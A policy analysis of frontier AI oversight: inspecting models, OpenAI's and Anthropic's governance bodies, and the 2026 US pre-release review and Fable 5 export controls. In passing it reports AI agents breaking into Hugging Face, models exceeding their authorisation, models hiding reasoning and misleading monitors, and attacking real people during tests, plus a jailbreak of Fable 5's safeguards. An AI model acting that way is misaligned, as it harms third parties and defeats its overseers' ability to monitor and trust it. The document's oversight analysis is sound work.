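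The most serious failure, the missing source code, began at Huawei's headquarters. The parliamentary committee wanted to put the engineers on GCHQ's payroll. This would have made them more independent but would not by itself have given them the rest of the code.

### Inspecting an AI model

Some of an AI developer's product is ordinary software, such as the programs that filter users' requests, and inspectors could read it much as the Banbury engineers did. But a model's weights are billions of numbers produced by training, and nobody can read through them to find out how the model will behave. Inspectors with full access still have to run the model and observe what it does. Anthropic had complete access to Mythos Preview in February 2026, but its 24-hour review missed the model's worst behaviour.

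Matching is easier for an AI model in one respect, because an inspector can calculate a digital fingerprint of the weights they tested and compare it with one from the weights on the company's servers. But the same weights can behave differently with other instructions, filters or tools, so the inspector would have to match those too. If the company is still training the model, the match may last only a day. Rebuilding the model to prove which data produced it would mean repeating the training, which is very expensive and might not produce identical weights.

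The pace of AI development is another obstacle. Banbury's engineers tried to evaluate each product every two years, but AI companies replace their best models within months. Government testers and embedded evaluators (outside assessors who work inside an AI company) would need to test new versions as they appear.

The NCSC's search in Shanghai would be easier to copy. Inspectors at an AI company could choose a model from its internal records, check that it was the version employees were using, and ask to see every incident involving it. They would still have to find out whether the records were complete.

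## OpenAI and Anthropic: investors, mission-holding bodies and state attorneys general

OpenAI and Anthropic have each given a body that does not represent investors the right to choose company directors. OpenAI's body can also stop a release, a power the engineers at Banbury lacked when they found faults in Huawei's products. Both companies are public benefit corporations, so Delaware law requires their directors to balance shareholders' financial interests against a stated public purpose and the interests of people the company affects.

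That duty does little by itself. *The Promise and Perils of Nontraditional Corporate AI Governance* (McDonnell and Rozenshtein, 2024) argues that a benefit corporation can use its public purpose as a pretext while it pursues profit. The paper finds OpenAI's and Anthropic's arrangements more promising because they determine who appoints the people in charge. But OpenAI's board had that kind of independence when it fired chief executive Sam Altman in November 2023, and he was reinstated within a week.

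### The dismissal of Sam Altman

In November 2023 OpenAI was a nonprofit that controlled a for-profit subsidiary. Investors could receive a capped share of the subsidiary's profits, but they had no vote on the nonprofit's directors, who chose their own successors. On 17 November four of the six directors dismissed Sam Altman, the chief executive, saying he had not been "consistently candid in his communications with the board". Nobody seriously disputed their legal right to remove him.

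Altman returned to OpenAI within five days of his dismissal. Microsoft had committed about $13 billion to the company and supplied its cloud computing, but it had no seat on the board and learned of the dismissal only just before the public did. It offered to hire Altman, his co-founder Greg Brockman and any colleagues who followed them. More than 700 of OpenAI's roughly 770 employees signed a letter threatening to leave. Many also stood to lose money if an upcoming sale of employees' stakes to investors, which valued OpenAI at about $86 billion, fell through.

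The directors could have refused to give in, but they might then have controlled a company with hardly any staff. Three of the four who had voted against Altman left the board. Microsoft gained a non-voting seat, which it later gave up.

The East India Company's directors recalled Lord Ellenborough, the governor-general of India, in 1844 against the prime minister's wishes. They had more success than OpenAI's board did when it fired Sam Altman in 2023. Most of OpenAI's employees threatened to follow Altman to Microsoft, but Ellenborough could not take the Company's army to a competitor.

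The board complained about the information it received. Helen Toner, one of the four directors, said in a 2024 interview that the board had learned of ChatGPT's launch from Twitter. She also said that Altman had given the board inaccurate information about the company's safety processes several times, so it could not tell how well they were working. The new directors disagreed with the old board about what had gone wrong. A law firm they hired concluded that the dismissal resulted from a breakdown of trust, not concern about product safety. It also found that the old board had acted without a full inquiry or letting Altman respond.

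Both accounts help explain why the board lost. The directors knew little about the company's operations, so they had little evidence to show its employees, who had to choose between a popular chief executive and a board that accused him without giving details.

### OpenAI after October 2025

In 2024 OpenAI proposed to end its nonprofit's control of the business. The plan could go ahead only if the attorneys general of California and Delaware did not object. California's attorney general supervises charities that hold assets in the state, while Delaware's represents the beneficiaries of Delaware charities, which for OpenAI means all of humanity.

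In April 2025 a group of nonprofits, labour leaders and foundations asked California to protect OpenAI's charitable assets. In its *Response to Petition for Attorney General Action* (2025), OpenAI complained that the petition spread "serious misconceptions" about its charitable focus. By then the company had agreed to leave the nonprofit in control. According to the Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025), the attorneys general of California and Delaware prompted this change.

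OpenAI completed the restructuring on 28 October 2025. The nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, controls a public benefit corporation that runs the business. OpenAI said at the time that the foundation would own about 26 per cent of the company and Microsoft about 27 per cent, with employees and other investors owning the rest. Later fundraising will have changed these figures, but the foundation's control does not depend on them, because it holds a special class of shares that gives it the sole right to appoint the company's directors and the right to remove them.

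This arrangement's main weakness is that the two boards have almost the same members. In September 2026, all but one of the foundation's directors also sat on the company's board, according to Not For Private Gain (2026), a campaign by lawyers critical of the restructuring. Most of the foundation's directors are therefore reviewing their own decisions when they supervise the company's board. Two directors who joined both boards in 2026 also run businesses that are significant OpenAI customers.

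### What the Safety and Security Committee may stop

The exception is Zico Kolter, a professor of machine learning at Carnegie Mellon University who chairs the foundation's Safety and Security Committee. He cannot be a director of the company, but he can attend all its board and committee meetings and receives all the safety information its directors receive.

The California Attorney General's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025) confirms that the committee can require safeguards or halt a model's release even when OpenAI's own risk thresholds would allow it. This power is important because the company writes those thresholds and the committee does not have to prove that anyone broke them.

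The committee also has "an effective approval right" over the company's actions on safety and security. OpenAI agreed to put this right into a contract and give the California attorney general a copy, but had not published the contract as of September 2026. Outsiders therefore cannot tell whether OpenAI needs the committee's approval to start a training run or let employees use a new model.

On safety and security issues, the company's directors may consider only OpenAI's mission, not shareholders' profits. The mission is to ensure that artificial general intelligence (AI that matches people at most work) benefits all of humanity. This rule is stricter than a benefit corporation's ordinary duty, but it would be difficult to enforce. A director who votes against a costly safeguard can say that it would not work, and an outsider would need good technical evidence to show that the real reason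 was money.

### What the states obtained

OpenAI made about 20 commitments to the two states. The most important for oversight are these:

- The foundation keeps its power over the company's directors, and the company keeps the foundation's mission.
- The Safety and Security Committee remains part of the foundation.
- The company gives the foundation the staff, technology and services it reasonably needs, free of charge. If they disagree about what it needs, the foundation decides.
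- Within a year, at least one foundation director besides Kolter must stay off the company's board.
- The company publishes a report every year on its progress towards the mission.

California must receive 21 days' written notice before the foundation agrees to sell control of the company, change its mission, reduce the foundation's rights over directors or move either headquarters out of the state. The notice counts as filed only once it contains all the material facts. Officials still have to realise when something is missing, which the Board of Control failed to do with Lieutenant-Colonel Geils's file. Delaware receives advance notice of significant changes in corporate governance.

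The California agreement requires OpenAI to give the attorney general advance notice of any material change to the committee's authority. None of the required notices concerns a particular model, so OpenAI does not have to tell the attorney general before it trains or releases one, or after one causes an accident. Senior executives must be available to meet the attorney general's office every quarter, and some of the foundation's directors must be available twice a year. OpenAI has promised to provide "timely information about its operations" for these meetings, but the agreement does not specify any safety records it must provide.

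If OpenAI breaks a promise in the agreement, California can take it to the Superior Court in San Francisco. Neither side can end the agreement without the other's consent. But the agreement sets no fines, and it does not say that the transactions on the notice list need the attorney general's approval, so he would probably have to persuade a judge to stop one. He also keeps his ordinary powers over charities. He decided not to object on the condition that what OpenAI had told him was accurate, and the agreement records that he relied solely on the company's information and assurances.

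Outsiders can check very little of this. When Not For Private Gain reviewed 20 commitments in September 2026, it could confirm that OpenAI was keeping five. It presumed compliance with eight more, mostly because nothing public suggested otherwise, and considered three potentially broken, including the rule that directors consider only the mission in safety decisions. The attorneys general should know more than the campaigners, but neither the timing nor the content of their meetings with OpenAI is public.

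### Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust

Anthropic created its trust in 2023. Anthropic's *The Long-Term Benefit Trust* describes five trustees who have no financial interest in the company and have experience in AI safety, national security, public policy and social enterprise. Only the trust holds Anthropic's Class T stock, which lets it elect and remove some of the directors. The number it could elect was to grow over time and as the company raised money.

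Anthropic said that directors appointed by the trust became a majority of the board on 14 April 2026, when Vas Narasimhan, chief executive of the drug company Novartis, joined. Anthropic had announced Claude Mythos Preview a week earlier, and its employees had begun using the model in February, before the trust's appointees were a majority. Kingston, a professor of business ethics, could not tell from the company's announcements which directors it counted as the trust's appointees, but he thought one was probably Daniela Amodei, Anthropic's president and co-founder. Jay Kreps, another appointee, left the board in May, and Kingston thought this left it evenly split between the trust's appointees and other directors.

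Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) offered the company's shares to the public in October, and trading began on 19 November. The Tech Portal's *Anthropic opens at $111.50, breaching $2Tn valuation, but has pared gains since* (2026) reports that the trust now elects four of the seven directors. The company has five classes of shares.

| Class | Main holders | Votes | Share of the company's value |
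|---|---|---|---|
| A | Public investors, founders | One per share, together 49.9 per cent on general matters | Yes |
| F | The seven co-founders, through a company called Founder LLC | 50.1 per cent on general matters | No |
| T | Long-Term Benefit Trust | Elects and removes four directors | No |
| E | Employees other than the founders | Limited matters only | No |
| N | Business partners such as Amazon and Google | None on general matters | Yes |

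The trust chooses four directors and the founders, with 50.1 per cent of the votes, choose the other three, so public investors cannot elect any director unless the founders agree. Each founder has one vote on how to use the Class F share, according to Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO*, so any four of them can decide an ordinary shareholder vote. UA.News' *Anthropic founders to hold 50.1% of voting rights* reports that Anthropic warned investors that the trust's and founders' interests might differ from their own.

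NDTV Profit's *Can An AI Trust Fire The CEO?* points out that the trust cannot dismiss Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, directly, because its power works through the board. To remove him, the trustees would have to persuade the directors they had appointed, or replace them. Managers also have a good deal of influence on the board. Because the trust elects most of the directors, Nasdaq treats Anthropic as a "controlled company" and excuses it from some rules on independence. The Standard's *Who controls powerful AI?* reports that Anthropic is using this exemption to put Daniela Amodei on the nominations and governance committee, which gives an executive a say over who oversees her.

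### Who can overrule the trust

Anthropic's lawyers did not make the trust permanent. Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance's *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (2023) explains that the original terms allowed three ways to amend it:

- The trustees and the shareholders could agree on a change.
- The trustees and the directors could agree on one, but only until the trust gained the power to elect most of the board.
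- A large enough majority of shareholders could make a change without the trustees' consent.

The majority needed for the last method would grow over time, as the technology became more powerful. The forum calls this method a failsafe that protects shareholders from the trustees. *Maybe Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless* objected that a body is hardly independent if investors can rewrite its powers. Critics worried most about Amazon and Google, which held large stakes and sold Anthropic computing power.

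The share offering seems to have moved the power to overrule the trust from outside investors to insiders. Amazon and Google hold Class N shares, which normally carry no votes. The blogger thezvi, in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, concludes from the filing that the founders and employees can together overrule the trust. Employees get votes for this purpose almost entirely in proportion to the shares they have pledged to charity. If that reading is right, Anthropic has given formal votes to its employees, and it was employees who forced OpenAI's board to back down in 2023.

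This choice has some merit, because employees know far more about the models than trustees do, and those who have pledged shares to charity may care about more than the share price. But employees also build the models and depend on the company for their careers. The founders have a large financial interest too. They hold about 1.7 billion Class A shares, including some options, worth roughly $141 billion at the offer price of $83. They have pledged to give away 80 per cent of their equity, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic leaders to control AI lab via ‘Founder LLC’*, which would still leave each with about $4 billion.

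The trust should become more powerful once most of the founders have left, because their special share expires at that point. The board will then divide into three groups that serve staggered three-year terms, so nobody could replace all the directors at once.

Anthropic also pledged 5 per cent of its shares to a new public benefit fund just before the offering. VandeHei and Allen (2026), in *AI takes on great experiment in self-rule*, put the total, including earlier promises by founders and employees, at about 20 per cent of the company. The offer price valued Anthropic at about $1.5 trillion, counting all potential shares, which would make the fund's 5 per cent worth $75 billion. The fund's shares carry no votes while it holds them, so it will not become another overseer. Altman has proposed giving 5 per cent of OpenAI to the federal government, which, unlike the fund, can make laws.

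### Can these people judge a safety decision?

Kolter has the technical knowledge to question OpenAI's researchers. But the Safety and Security Committee consists of part-time directors, and Not For Private Gain found no public evidence that the foundation employs anyone to help it oversee the company. When lawyers in Elon Musk's lawsuit against Altman asked whether the foundation had staff for AI safety research, Bret Taylor, the chairman of both boards, called it a "grantmaking organization" and said the company was the part of OpenAI that "ensures safety".

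The agreement with the states allows the foundation to ask the company for engineers. But they would presumably remain company employees and return to their old managers afterwards, so they would be in much the same position as Boeing's authorised representatives. The committee would do better to hire a few people of its own and use the agreement to get them access.

Anthropic's trustees have less technical expertise than the company's description of the trust suggests. By August 2026 Kingston could find only three of them: Neil "Buddy" Shah, who works in global health; Richard Fontaine, a foreign-policy specialist; and Ben Bernanke, the former chairman of the Federal Reserve. Paul Christiano, who researches how to keep AI under human control, was one of the original five trustees but left in 2024. Kingston thinks the remaining trustees could represent concerns about foreign policy and economic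 disruption well, but concerns about losing control of AI less well. Anthropic's board also has a safety and risk committee, whose members at the time of the offering were Narasimhan and Chris Liddell, a former White House official. The White House Accord of September 2026 calls for this kind of committee too.

The states took professional advice on the restructuring. Delaware's attorney general hired outside lawyers and a financial adviser, Moelis & Company, to analyse it. California can hire experts at the foundation's expense, but only to review the transactions that require 21 days' notice, so it would need other funding to have a computer scientist examine a model.

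Outsiders can ask some of the most useful questions without being engineers. Before Anthropic's employees began using Mythos Preview, a trustee or director could have asked whether the test sessions were as long as the ones employees would run. State lawyers are also well qualified to find out whether OpenAI's committee received the reports it was entitled to. But someone has to know enough to recognise an evasive answer, and Kolter is the only overseer who clearly does.

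### How they used their powers in 2026

In May 2026 Kolter testified at the Musk trial that his committee had twice formally asked OpenAI to delay models. He said that on many other occasions it had asked for more information before its final review, which also caused delays, and that the company had not resisted. This is the best public evidence that either company's mission-holding body has affected a release. Kolter did not say which models the committee had delayed or why, so his testimony does not show whether the committee prevented a serious mistake or waited a few days for a missing test.

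The committee's role in OpenAI's worst incident of the year is unclear. On 27 June, OpenAI's staff linked suspicious activity by its AI agents to a cybersecurity test but advised that the test did not need to stop. Agents crashed an internal server on 4 July, and the company patched it and resumed testing three days later. The agents then broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. OpenAI discovered its role about a week after the attack, once Hugging Face had publicly disclosed the breach.

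Not For Private Gain could not establish whether anyone had told the committee about the earlier trouble. OpenAI later said the committee would oversee the investigation. A power to halt releases was little use here because the company had not yet proposed a release. The committee's broader right to approve decisions might have covered the decision to resume testing, but only if someone had asked for its approval.

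In August OpenAI paused some training and testing of Astra, its next model, because of the model's hacking abilities. Not For Private Gain credits the company with this pause and does not indicate that the committee ordered it. Its September review also records no case in which California or Delaware used the agreements to challenge a safety decision.

Less is publicly known about Anthropic's trust. Its known decisions are board appointments. There is no public account of it delaying a model or intervening after an incident, including when an Anthropic model sent a false homicide tip to the Philadelphia police. The trustees may have raised concerns privately, as British ministers did with the East India Company, but neither they nor Anthropic has published evidence of this.

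### The case for these structures and the case against

Defenders can point to Denmark, where charitable foundations control many companies. McDonnell and Rozenshtein report that studies generally find these companies perform about as well as ordinary ones, often with somewhat less risk and more stability. The evidence on their social effects is thinner but fairly positive. A board that does not fear its shareholders may find it easier to plan for the long term. However, the Danish companies are not usually racing to build a dangerous technology, and they rarely need hundreds of billions of dollars from outsiders.

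Not For Private Gain's *Statement on OpenAI’s Restructuring* (2025) said the states had secured a substantial improvement on the company's first proposal, mainly because of the mission-only rule for safety decisions. It still called the restructuring contrary to OpenAI's charitable purpose.

McDonnell and Rozenshtein worry most that these structures will reassure regulators who would otherwise supervise the companies more closely. They also doubt that one company's caution would achieve much if its competitors carried on. Anthropic seems to share this doubt. According to thezvi, Anthropic's filing commits the company to accepting embedded evaluators but treats slowing down as something the whole industry would have to do together. He regards the trust as a sound governance body, but not one devoted to AI safety.

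Financial pressure could limit Anthropic's board as it limited OpenAI's in 2023. By November 2026 Anthropic had committed about $895 billion to purchases and leases, nearly all for computing, with almost $70 billion of the total due within a year. Its contracts with Google and Amazon alone require it to pay about $221 billion, however little computing it uses. These suppliers have no general votes, but Anthropic would still owe them the money if its board stopped sales of a model.

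Anthropic could afford a short pause. It had $131.8 billion in cash and short-term investments at the end of September and raised over $100 billion more in November, enough to pay the coming year's commitments more than three times over. WGCU's *Investors scramble for a piece of AI giant Anthropic in blockbuster IPO* (2026) reports that the shares rose 17 per cent on their first day, so investors were willing to buy without much say in how the company was run. But they might not tolerate a year-long pause, and neither might employees whose wealth is in the shares. If thezvi is right, those employees and the founders could vote to overrule the trust.

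McDonnell and Rozenshtein suggest that regulators could appoint one or a few directors, or send observers to board meetings. The state would then get information without controlling the company or depending on executives to decide what to mention at a quarterly meeting. But a government director would still have relied on OpenAI's staff to report the suspicious activity of June 2026, and the staff did not think it serious enough to stop the test.

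## United States review of frontier models before release in 2026

In 2026 the American government, which had no director on the board of OpenAI or Anthropic, asked developers to let officials test their most powerful models before release. When officials objected to two models that Anthropic had already released, the Commerce Department used export controls to stop foreigners from using them. The White House called the testing voluntary, but in June and July both companies kept a new model from most of their customers until the government's concerns were settled.

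### From Mythos to the June order

OpenAI and Anthropic agreed in 2024 to let the Commerce Department test their models before release. The department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology, now does this testing. On 5 May 2026 CAISI signed similar agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI, according to Machine Herald's *CAISI Signs Frontier AI Testing Agreements With Google DeepMind, Microsoft, and xAI* (2026), an AI-written news report.

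By then, Claude Mythos Preview's hacking abilities had prompted a debate about going further. Tom's Hardware's *Trump signs AI executive order seeking 30-day government access to frontier models* reports that officials briefed Anthropic, Google and OpenAI on a planned executive order, and that an early draft would have required review before release.

President Trump was due to sign a version of the executive order on 21 May but postponed it, saying he disliked "certain aspects". Mitchell (2026), in *Trump Signs Scaled-Back Executive Order on Preventing AI Cyber Threats*, reports that David Sacks, Trump's former AI adviser, and other technology leaders had called the president. Mitchell describes the May version as broader than the final one, while Lennett (2026), in *Trump Signs Previously Shelved AI Executive Order*, calls the two nearly identical. A comparison by the lobbying firm BGR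 (2026) supports Lennett, finding two notable differences. Under the final version, the government would get a model for up to 30 days instead of 90 (some in the industry had wanted 14), and the Commerce Secretary would join the officials to be consulted.

On 2 June, President Trump signed *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), an order that gave officials 60 days to develop a classified test of AI models' hacking abilities and a voluntary framework for reviewing the most capable models. The director of the National Security Agency, which spies on foreign communications and protects the government's own, decides which models are capable enough to count as "covered frontier models". Developers can then give the government access to these models for up to 30 days before any other outside partner gets them.

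### Nineteen days without Fable 5

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 on 9 June, a week after Trump signed the order and well before the framework was ready. Both use the same underlying model. Fable 5 was for general use and had strong safeguards against hacking, while Mythos 5 had fewer and went only to selected organisations for defensive work. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) says that the US government, Britain's AI Security Institute and private testers had helped the company look for weaknesses in Fable's safeguards before the launch.

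At 5:21 p.m. on 12 June, Anthropic received a letter from the Commerce Department forbidding it to give any foreign national, including its own foreign employees, access to either model. Anthropic could not check its users' nationality in real time, so it switched both models off for everyone.

The government acted after learning that Amazon's researchers had found a jailbreak, a way past Fable 5's safeguards. The government and Anthropic disagree about how serious it was. According to Fox Business' *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models*, Amazon and five other companies had found a workaround that gave access to the full hacking abilities of Anthropic's more advanced model. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) says the method only got the model to identify some software flaws and, in one case, write code showing how to exploit one.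 Several weaker models could find the same flaws, and every model Anthropic tested could write the same code.

Anthropic had an interest in playing down the problem, but others could check much of its claim because several of the models it compared were publicly available. The government's letter gave no technical details. According to The Executive Brief's *In 24 hours, White House exports controls hit Anthropic’s Fable 5*, an unsigned digest of press reports, officials showed Amazon's findings to the NSA and believed they had proof. The officials first urged Anthropic to withdraw the model voluntarily. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, asked for more time and information.

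Anthropic then worked with the government on a new classifier, a smaller AI system that blocks dangerous requests. The company says the classifier stops Amazon's method in more than 99 per cent of cases but also blocks harmless programming work more often. The government let some American organisations use Mythos 5 again on 26 June and lifted the controls on both models four days later. Fable 5 returned on 1 July.

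Anthropic reports that government researchers at CAISI tested the safeguards in place when the Commerce Department acted and the new ones, and agreed that both were extremely strong. The department's decision could still have been reasonable, since even strong safeguards may not be enough for a model with such abilities. But the government did not explain why it reached that conclusion.

### Whether using a model is an export

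The department used an "is informed" letter, which privately tells one company that it needs a licence for a particular export. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* questions whether the law allowed this. One of the rules the department cited concerns military intelligence in a few countries, such as Russia and China, but the letter covered foreigners of every nationality.

Under American export rules, releasing controlled technology to a foreigner inside the United States counts as exporting it to that person's country. But someone who types a question into Fable 5 never sees the model's weights or source code. The Commerce Department has treated cloud computing as a service outside these rules, and it said in 2016 that potential access to a technology does not count as releasing it.

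The department's best argument is that a rival could ask a model huge numbers of questions and train its own on the answers, as Anthropic has accused Chinese laboratories of doing. The essay argues in response that programmers can also, with difficulty, reconstruct source code from a finished program, yet the rules on releases to foreigners in the United States expressly exclude finished programs. A separate Biden administration rule would have controlled model weights directly, but Trump's Commerce Department cancelled it in May 2025.

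A legal technology company challenged the directive in court on 23 June. Anthropic obeyed the directive at once, so the models became unavailable despite doubts about its legality.

### GPT-5.6 and its approved customers

On 26 June OpenAI launched GPT-5.6, whose most capable version is called Sol. OpenAI said it had shown the government its plans and the models' abilities beforehand. At the government's request, it first gave access to a small group of partners and told officials who they were. *GPT-5.6 Lands in Limbo* reports that there were around 20 organisations in the group. The Next Web (2026), citing Bloomberg, reports that the government approved each partner individually and that no American company had launched a frontier model this way before.

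OpenAI complied with the arrangement but objected to it. Fortune (2026) quotes the company as saying that this kind of access process should not become the "long-term default". The company also said it was working with officials on a "repeatable process for future model releases".

CAISI did more testing during the preview, and OpenAI kept technical experts in Washington to answer its questions. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reports that the administration gave OpenAI approval on 7 July for a general launch two days later. A White House official disputed this, saying that "no such permission is required or granted" and that companies alone decide when to release a model.

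Other administration statements are hard to reconcile with that. When the controls on Anthropic ended, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wrote that the government had worked with the company "to analyze and approve Fable 5", as quoted in Enterprise AI World's *Anthropic Enables the Redeployment of Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*.

### The secret framework and GPT-6 Astra

The White House finished the framework by its deadline in early August but did not publish it. The Next Web reports that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic had reviewed a draft. The framework itself is not classified, although its tests and thresholds are. *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework* (Forlini, 2026) reports that officials went through it with a select group of companies, including Microsoft, on 4 August. CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026)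 reported that it was still unpublished on 10 September.

OpenAI began releasing GPT-6 Astra in stages on 3 September (Ruberry, 2026, *OpenAI begins phased rollout of GPT-6 Astra model*). It was OpenAI's first major release after the government completed the framework. The staged release is poor evidence of what the government did, because although it resembles the GPT-5.6 preview, companies also stage releases for their own reasons. Because the framework is secret, outsiders cannot use its rules to determine whether Astra met the threshold or how long officials should have had the model.

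OpenAI itself held back the next version, GPT-6.1 Astra, in late September, partly because the model was not good enough at staying within what users had authorised. On 17 November it released GPT-6.2 Astra instead, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026).

### A review step by step

The June order and the two cases from that summer partly show how a review works. The table lists what the order provides and what the government has not disclosed.

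| Step | What the June order provides | What is not public |
|---|---|---|
| Deciding whether a model is covered | The developer can ask, and the NSA's director decides | The test, the threshold and the models covered |
| Giving access | Officials can have the model for up to 30 days before other partners | Whether they also get a version without safeguards, and which documents come with it |
| Testing | A classified test of hacking ability | Any other tests, and the results |
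| Choosing the first partners | The government and the developer choose together | The criteria and the names |
| General release | The developer decides | What officials do if they object |

The order mentions access to models but does not require a developer to hand over test records or logs of how its employees have used a model. Anthropic has promised to do more than the order requires by giving officials early access to safeguards as well as models, telling them quickly about serious jailbreaks, and assigning its own engineers to work alongside them.

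The classified test measures only hacking ability. A model that helps someone make a biological weapon or deceives the people monitoring it could still fall below the threshold. Officials may run other tests under CAISI's separate agreements with the companies, but the order does not require them.

The 30-day limit also does not cap the total wait before general release. It covers only the time before the developer gives the model to its first partners, and the order does not limit how long those partners can have it before everyone else. GPT-5.6's preview took another 13 days. The order creates no rights that a company could enforce in court, so a developer could not use it to sue officials who took too long.

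### How a voluntary review becomes binding

A White House official told Axios that the June order rules out compulsory approval of new models, but its wording is narrower. The order states that nothing in its section on frontier models authorises a licensing or approval requirement, and a later section preserves agencies' existing legal powers. The Commerce Department could therefore still use its export powers ten days after Trump signed the order.

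At a congressional hearing in July, Representative Ami Bera asked Jeffrey Kessler, who runs the department's export control bureau, whether the government could make the next developer come forward. Kessler answered that companies now knew the bureau had "tools at our disposal" to limit a model's distribution if they did not follow the order's voluntary route, according to S&P Global. The law firm Ropes & Gray (2026) had already called the order a voluntary framework with mandatory implications.

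A simple calculation shows why a company might give in to this threat. Suppose a review delays a release by 13 days, as with GPT-5.6, and a company that skips the review risks an export ban that forces it to withdraw its model for 19 days, as with Fable 5. If each lost day does the company the same harm, it should accept the review once it thinks the risk of a ban is above 68 per cent (13 ÷ 19). But withdrawing a model also disrupts customers who already rely on it. If that makes a day of withdrawal three times as harmful as a day of delay, the threshold falls to 23 per cent.

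The calculation assumes that accepting the review protects a company from a ban. Anthropic let the government test Fable's safeguards before the launch but still received the letter three days after it. A company in that position might ask for something close to official approval, even though the White House says no such approval exists.

Export controls are also a crude way to stop a release. They apply to foreigners, but the government worried that someone might use Fable 5 for hacking, which an American could do too. The ban stopped Americans from using the model only because Anthropic could not tell them apart from foreign users. A company that checked its customers' passports could have kept selling the model in the United States.

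Kessler said the bureau can issue an "is informed" letter without formal approval from the State, Defense and Energy departments, which review ordinary export licences.

### What the reviewers know

Kessler was asked whether his own bureau had analysed Fable 5, and he said that this was the job of CAISI, elsewhere in the department. The people who could stop a model were therefore relying on a different team to understand it, much as the FAA officials who approved the 737 MAX's manual relied on others to know how MCAS worked.

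CAISI is small and has had an unsettled history. It began as the US AI Safety Institute, and Congress allowed it up to $10 million in 2024. Its first director left in February 2025, soon after Trump took office. In June 2025, Lutnick renamed it and gave its mission more emphasis on national security and competition with China. The June 2026 order does not mention CAISI. It lists NIST's director among the officials to be consulted and provides no new money for testing.

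The export bureau, by contrast, was asking Congress to raise its enforcement budget from $122 million to $301 million. Most of the bureau's work is unrelated to AI, so the two budgets are not directly comparable. But if Congress funded enforcement and not testing, the government would be better able to stop models but would not know much more about which ones to stop.

CAISI also depends on the companies it tests. They supply the models and the experts who explain them, and Anthropic has offered a large amount of computing power for government research and testing. This is a sensible way to make up for a small budget, and company funding doesn't rule out criticism, since Huawei paid for some reports that were very critical of it. But Huawei's centre had permanent staff, whereas a developer whose promises are voluntary could provide fewer experts or less computing power after a bad result.

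The NSA is better placed to judge a model's hacking abilities because its staff break into foreign computer systems for a living and can assess the model without relying on the developer's claims. But the NSA may also want to use what it finds. If it learns of a new way to attack computers, it has a reason to keep the flaw secret, even though fixing it would make the public safer.

Britain's AI Security Institute, a government body that began in 2023 with £100 million, gives outsiders more information because it publishes many of its findings. In August 2026 it reported that models from Anthropic and OpenAI had attacked "real people and organizations" during its tests (Muncaster, 2026, *Frontier Models Engage in Unsanctioned Behavior During Testing*). The report embarrassed both companies and showed that testing a capable model can itself be dangerous. By comparison, Anthropic summed up CAISI's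 opinion of Fable 5's safeguards in one sentence of its announcement, without any results.

Publication may make companies less willing to take part. In September, Kelly (2026) reported in *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* that the British institute would not get to test new models from either company, and that Anthropic had declined twice within a month. The companies may have had other reasons, such as time pressure or American security concerns. But Britain could not threaten them as Kessler did, because it does not control American companies' exports.

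### What a review at release misses

Anthropic's staff used Mythos Preview widely for six weeks before the company announced it on 7 April 2026. Under the June order, the government's 30 days would have begun on 8 March at the earliest, 12 days after that use began. The 90 days in the May draft would have begun on 7 January. Officials could then have seen the model before employees did, but it was probably still in training, and they would have had to test it again later.

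Some of the year's worst incidents did not involve a release. In July, OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face during an internal test. OpenAI never released GPT-6.1 Astra, but it had to run the model to learn that it exceeded its instructions. The government would have known about either model only if the company chose to tell it.

In November, Axios reported that some unreleased models at OpenAI and Anthropic had hidden how they reached their answers or given misleading explanations to satisfy the people monitoring them. The report drew on more than two dozen sources, according to IBTimes UK's *AI Staffers at Anthropic and OpenAI Reportedly Warn Unreleased Models Are Too*. An Anthropic spokesperson told Axios that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe". A developer can avoid a review that applies only to releases by continuing to use the model internally, where it may do more damage.

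Models that speed up AI research make this gap more serious. InfoCity's *OpenAI представила флагманские модели GPT-6.2 Astra и Sol* (2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra is the first model OpenAI has released with a "high" rating for AI self-improvement, meaning it can speed up the development of new AI. A developer benefits from this as soon as its own researchers start using the model. OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) has a section on internal deployment, but the company published the card on release day.

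A review before release also ends too early to catch some flaws. The government learned of Amazon's jailbreak within three days of Fable 5's release, even though testers had spent thousands of hours on the model's safeguards. Millions of users will try things that a few dozen testers did not think of, so the government needed some way to act after the release, even if an export ban was a poor one.

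### Who should be able to stop a release

Anthropic supports giving the government legal power to block unsafe releases, provided that the process is transparent, fair and based on technical facts. It said so on the day it was cut off from its models' customers. The argument for a statute has been stronger since June, because the government has shown that it will stop models without one. A statute could at least require officials to give reasons and meet deadlines.

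De Mooy (2026), in *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer*, also accepts review in principle and suggests how a government could publish rules without publishing its tests. For decades, export rules on encryption specified the key length above which a product was controlled, while the government kept its assessment methods secret. With a public threshold for AI, based on computing power or particular hacking abilities, a developer would know whether it had to submit a model.

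Kessler told Congress that he did not think more regulation meant more national security. Opponents of compulsory review can add that a law would give the same officials more power but no more knowledge. The earlier pre-clearance calculation showed that a review that misses most harmful proposals can be worse for the public than refusing every proposal. Anthropic also has a commercial interest in rules that would bind its competitors equally. These are good reasons to pay for better testing before making approval compulsory, but they do not justify leaving the existing export powers as vague as they are.

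Other critics fear that officials will use the power politically. Juan Londoño of the Cato Institute told The Register that if the government helps choose a model's first users, it could use that role against companies that had quarrelled with the administration. Anthropic was one such company. Shortly before the Mythos Preview announcement, the Pentagon labelled it a supply chain risk, which barred defence contractors from using its technology, and Anthropic sued. There is no proof that this dispute influenced the June letter. But because the letter was private and gave no details, the government could not easily show that it had treated Anthropic like any other company.

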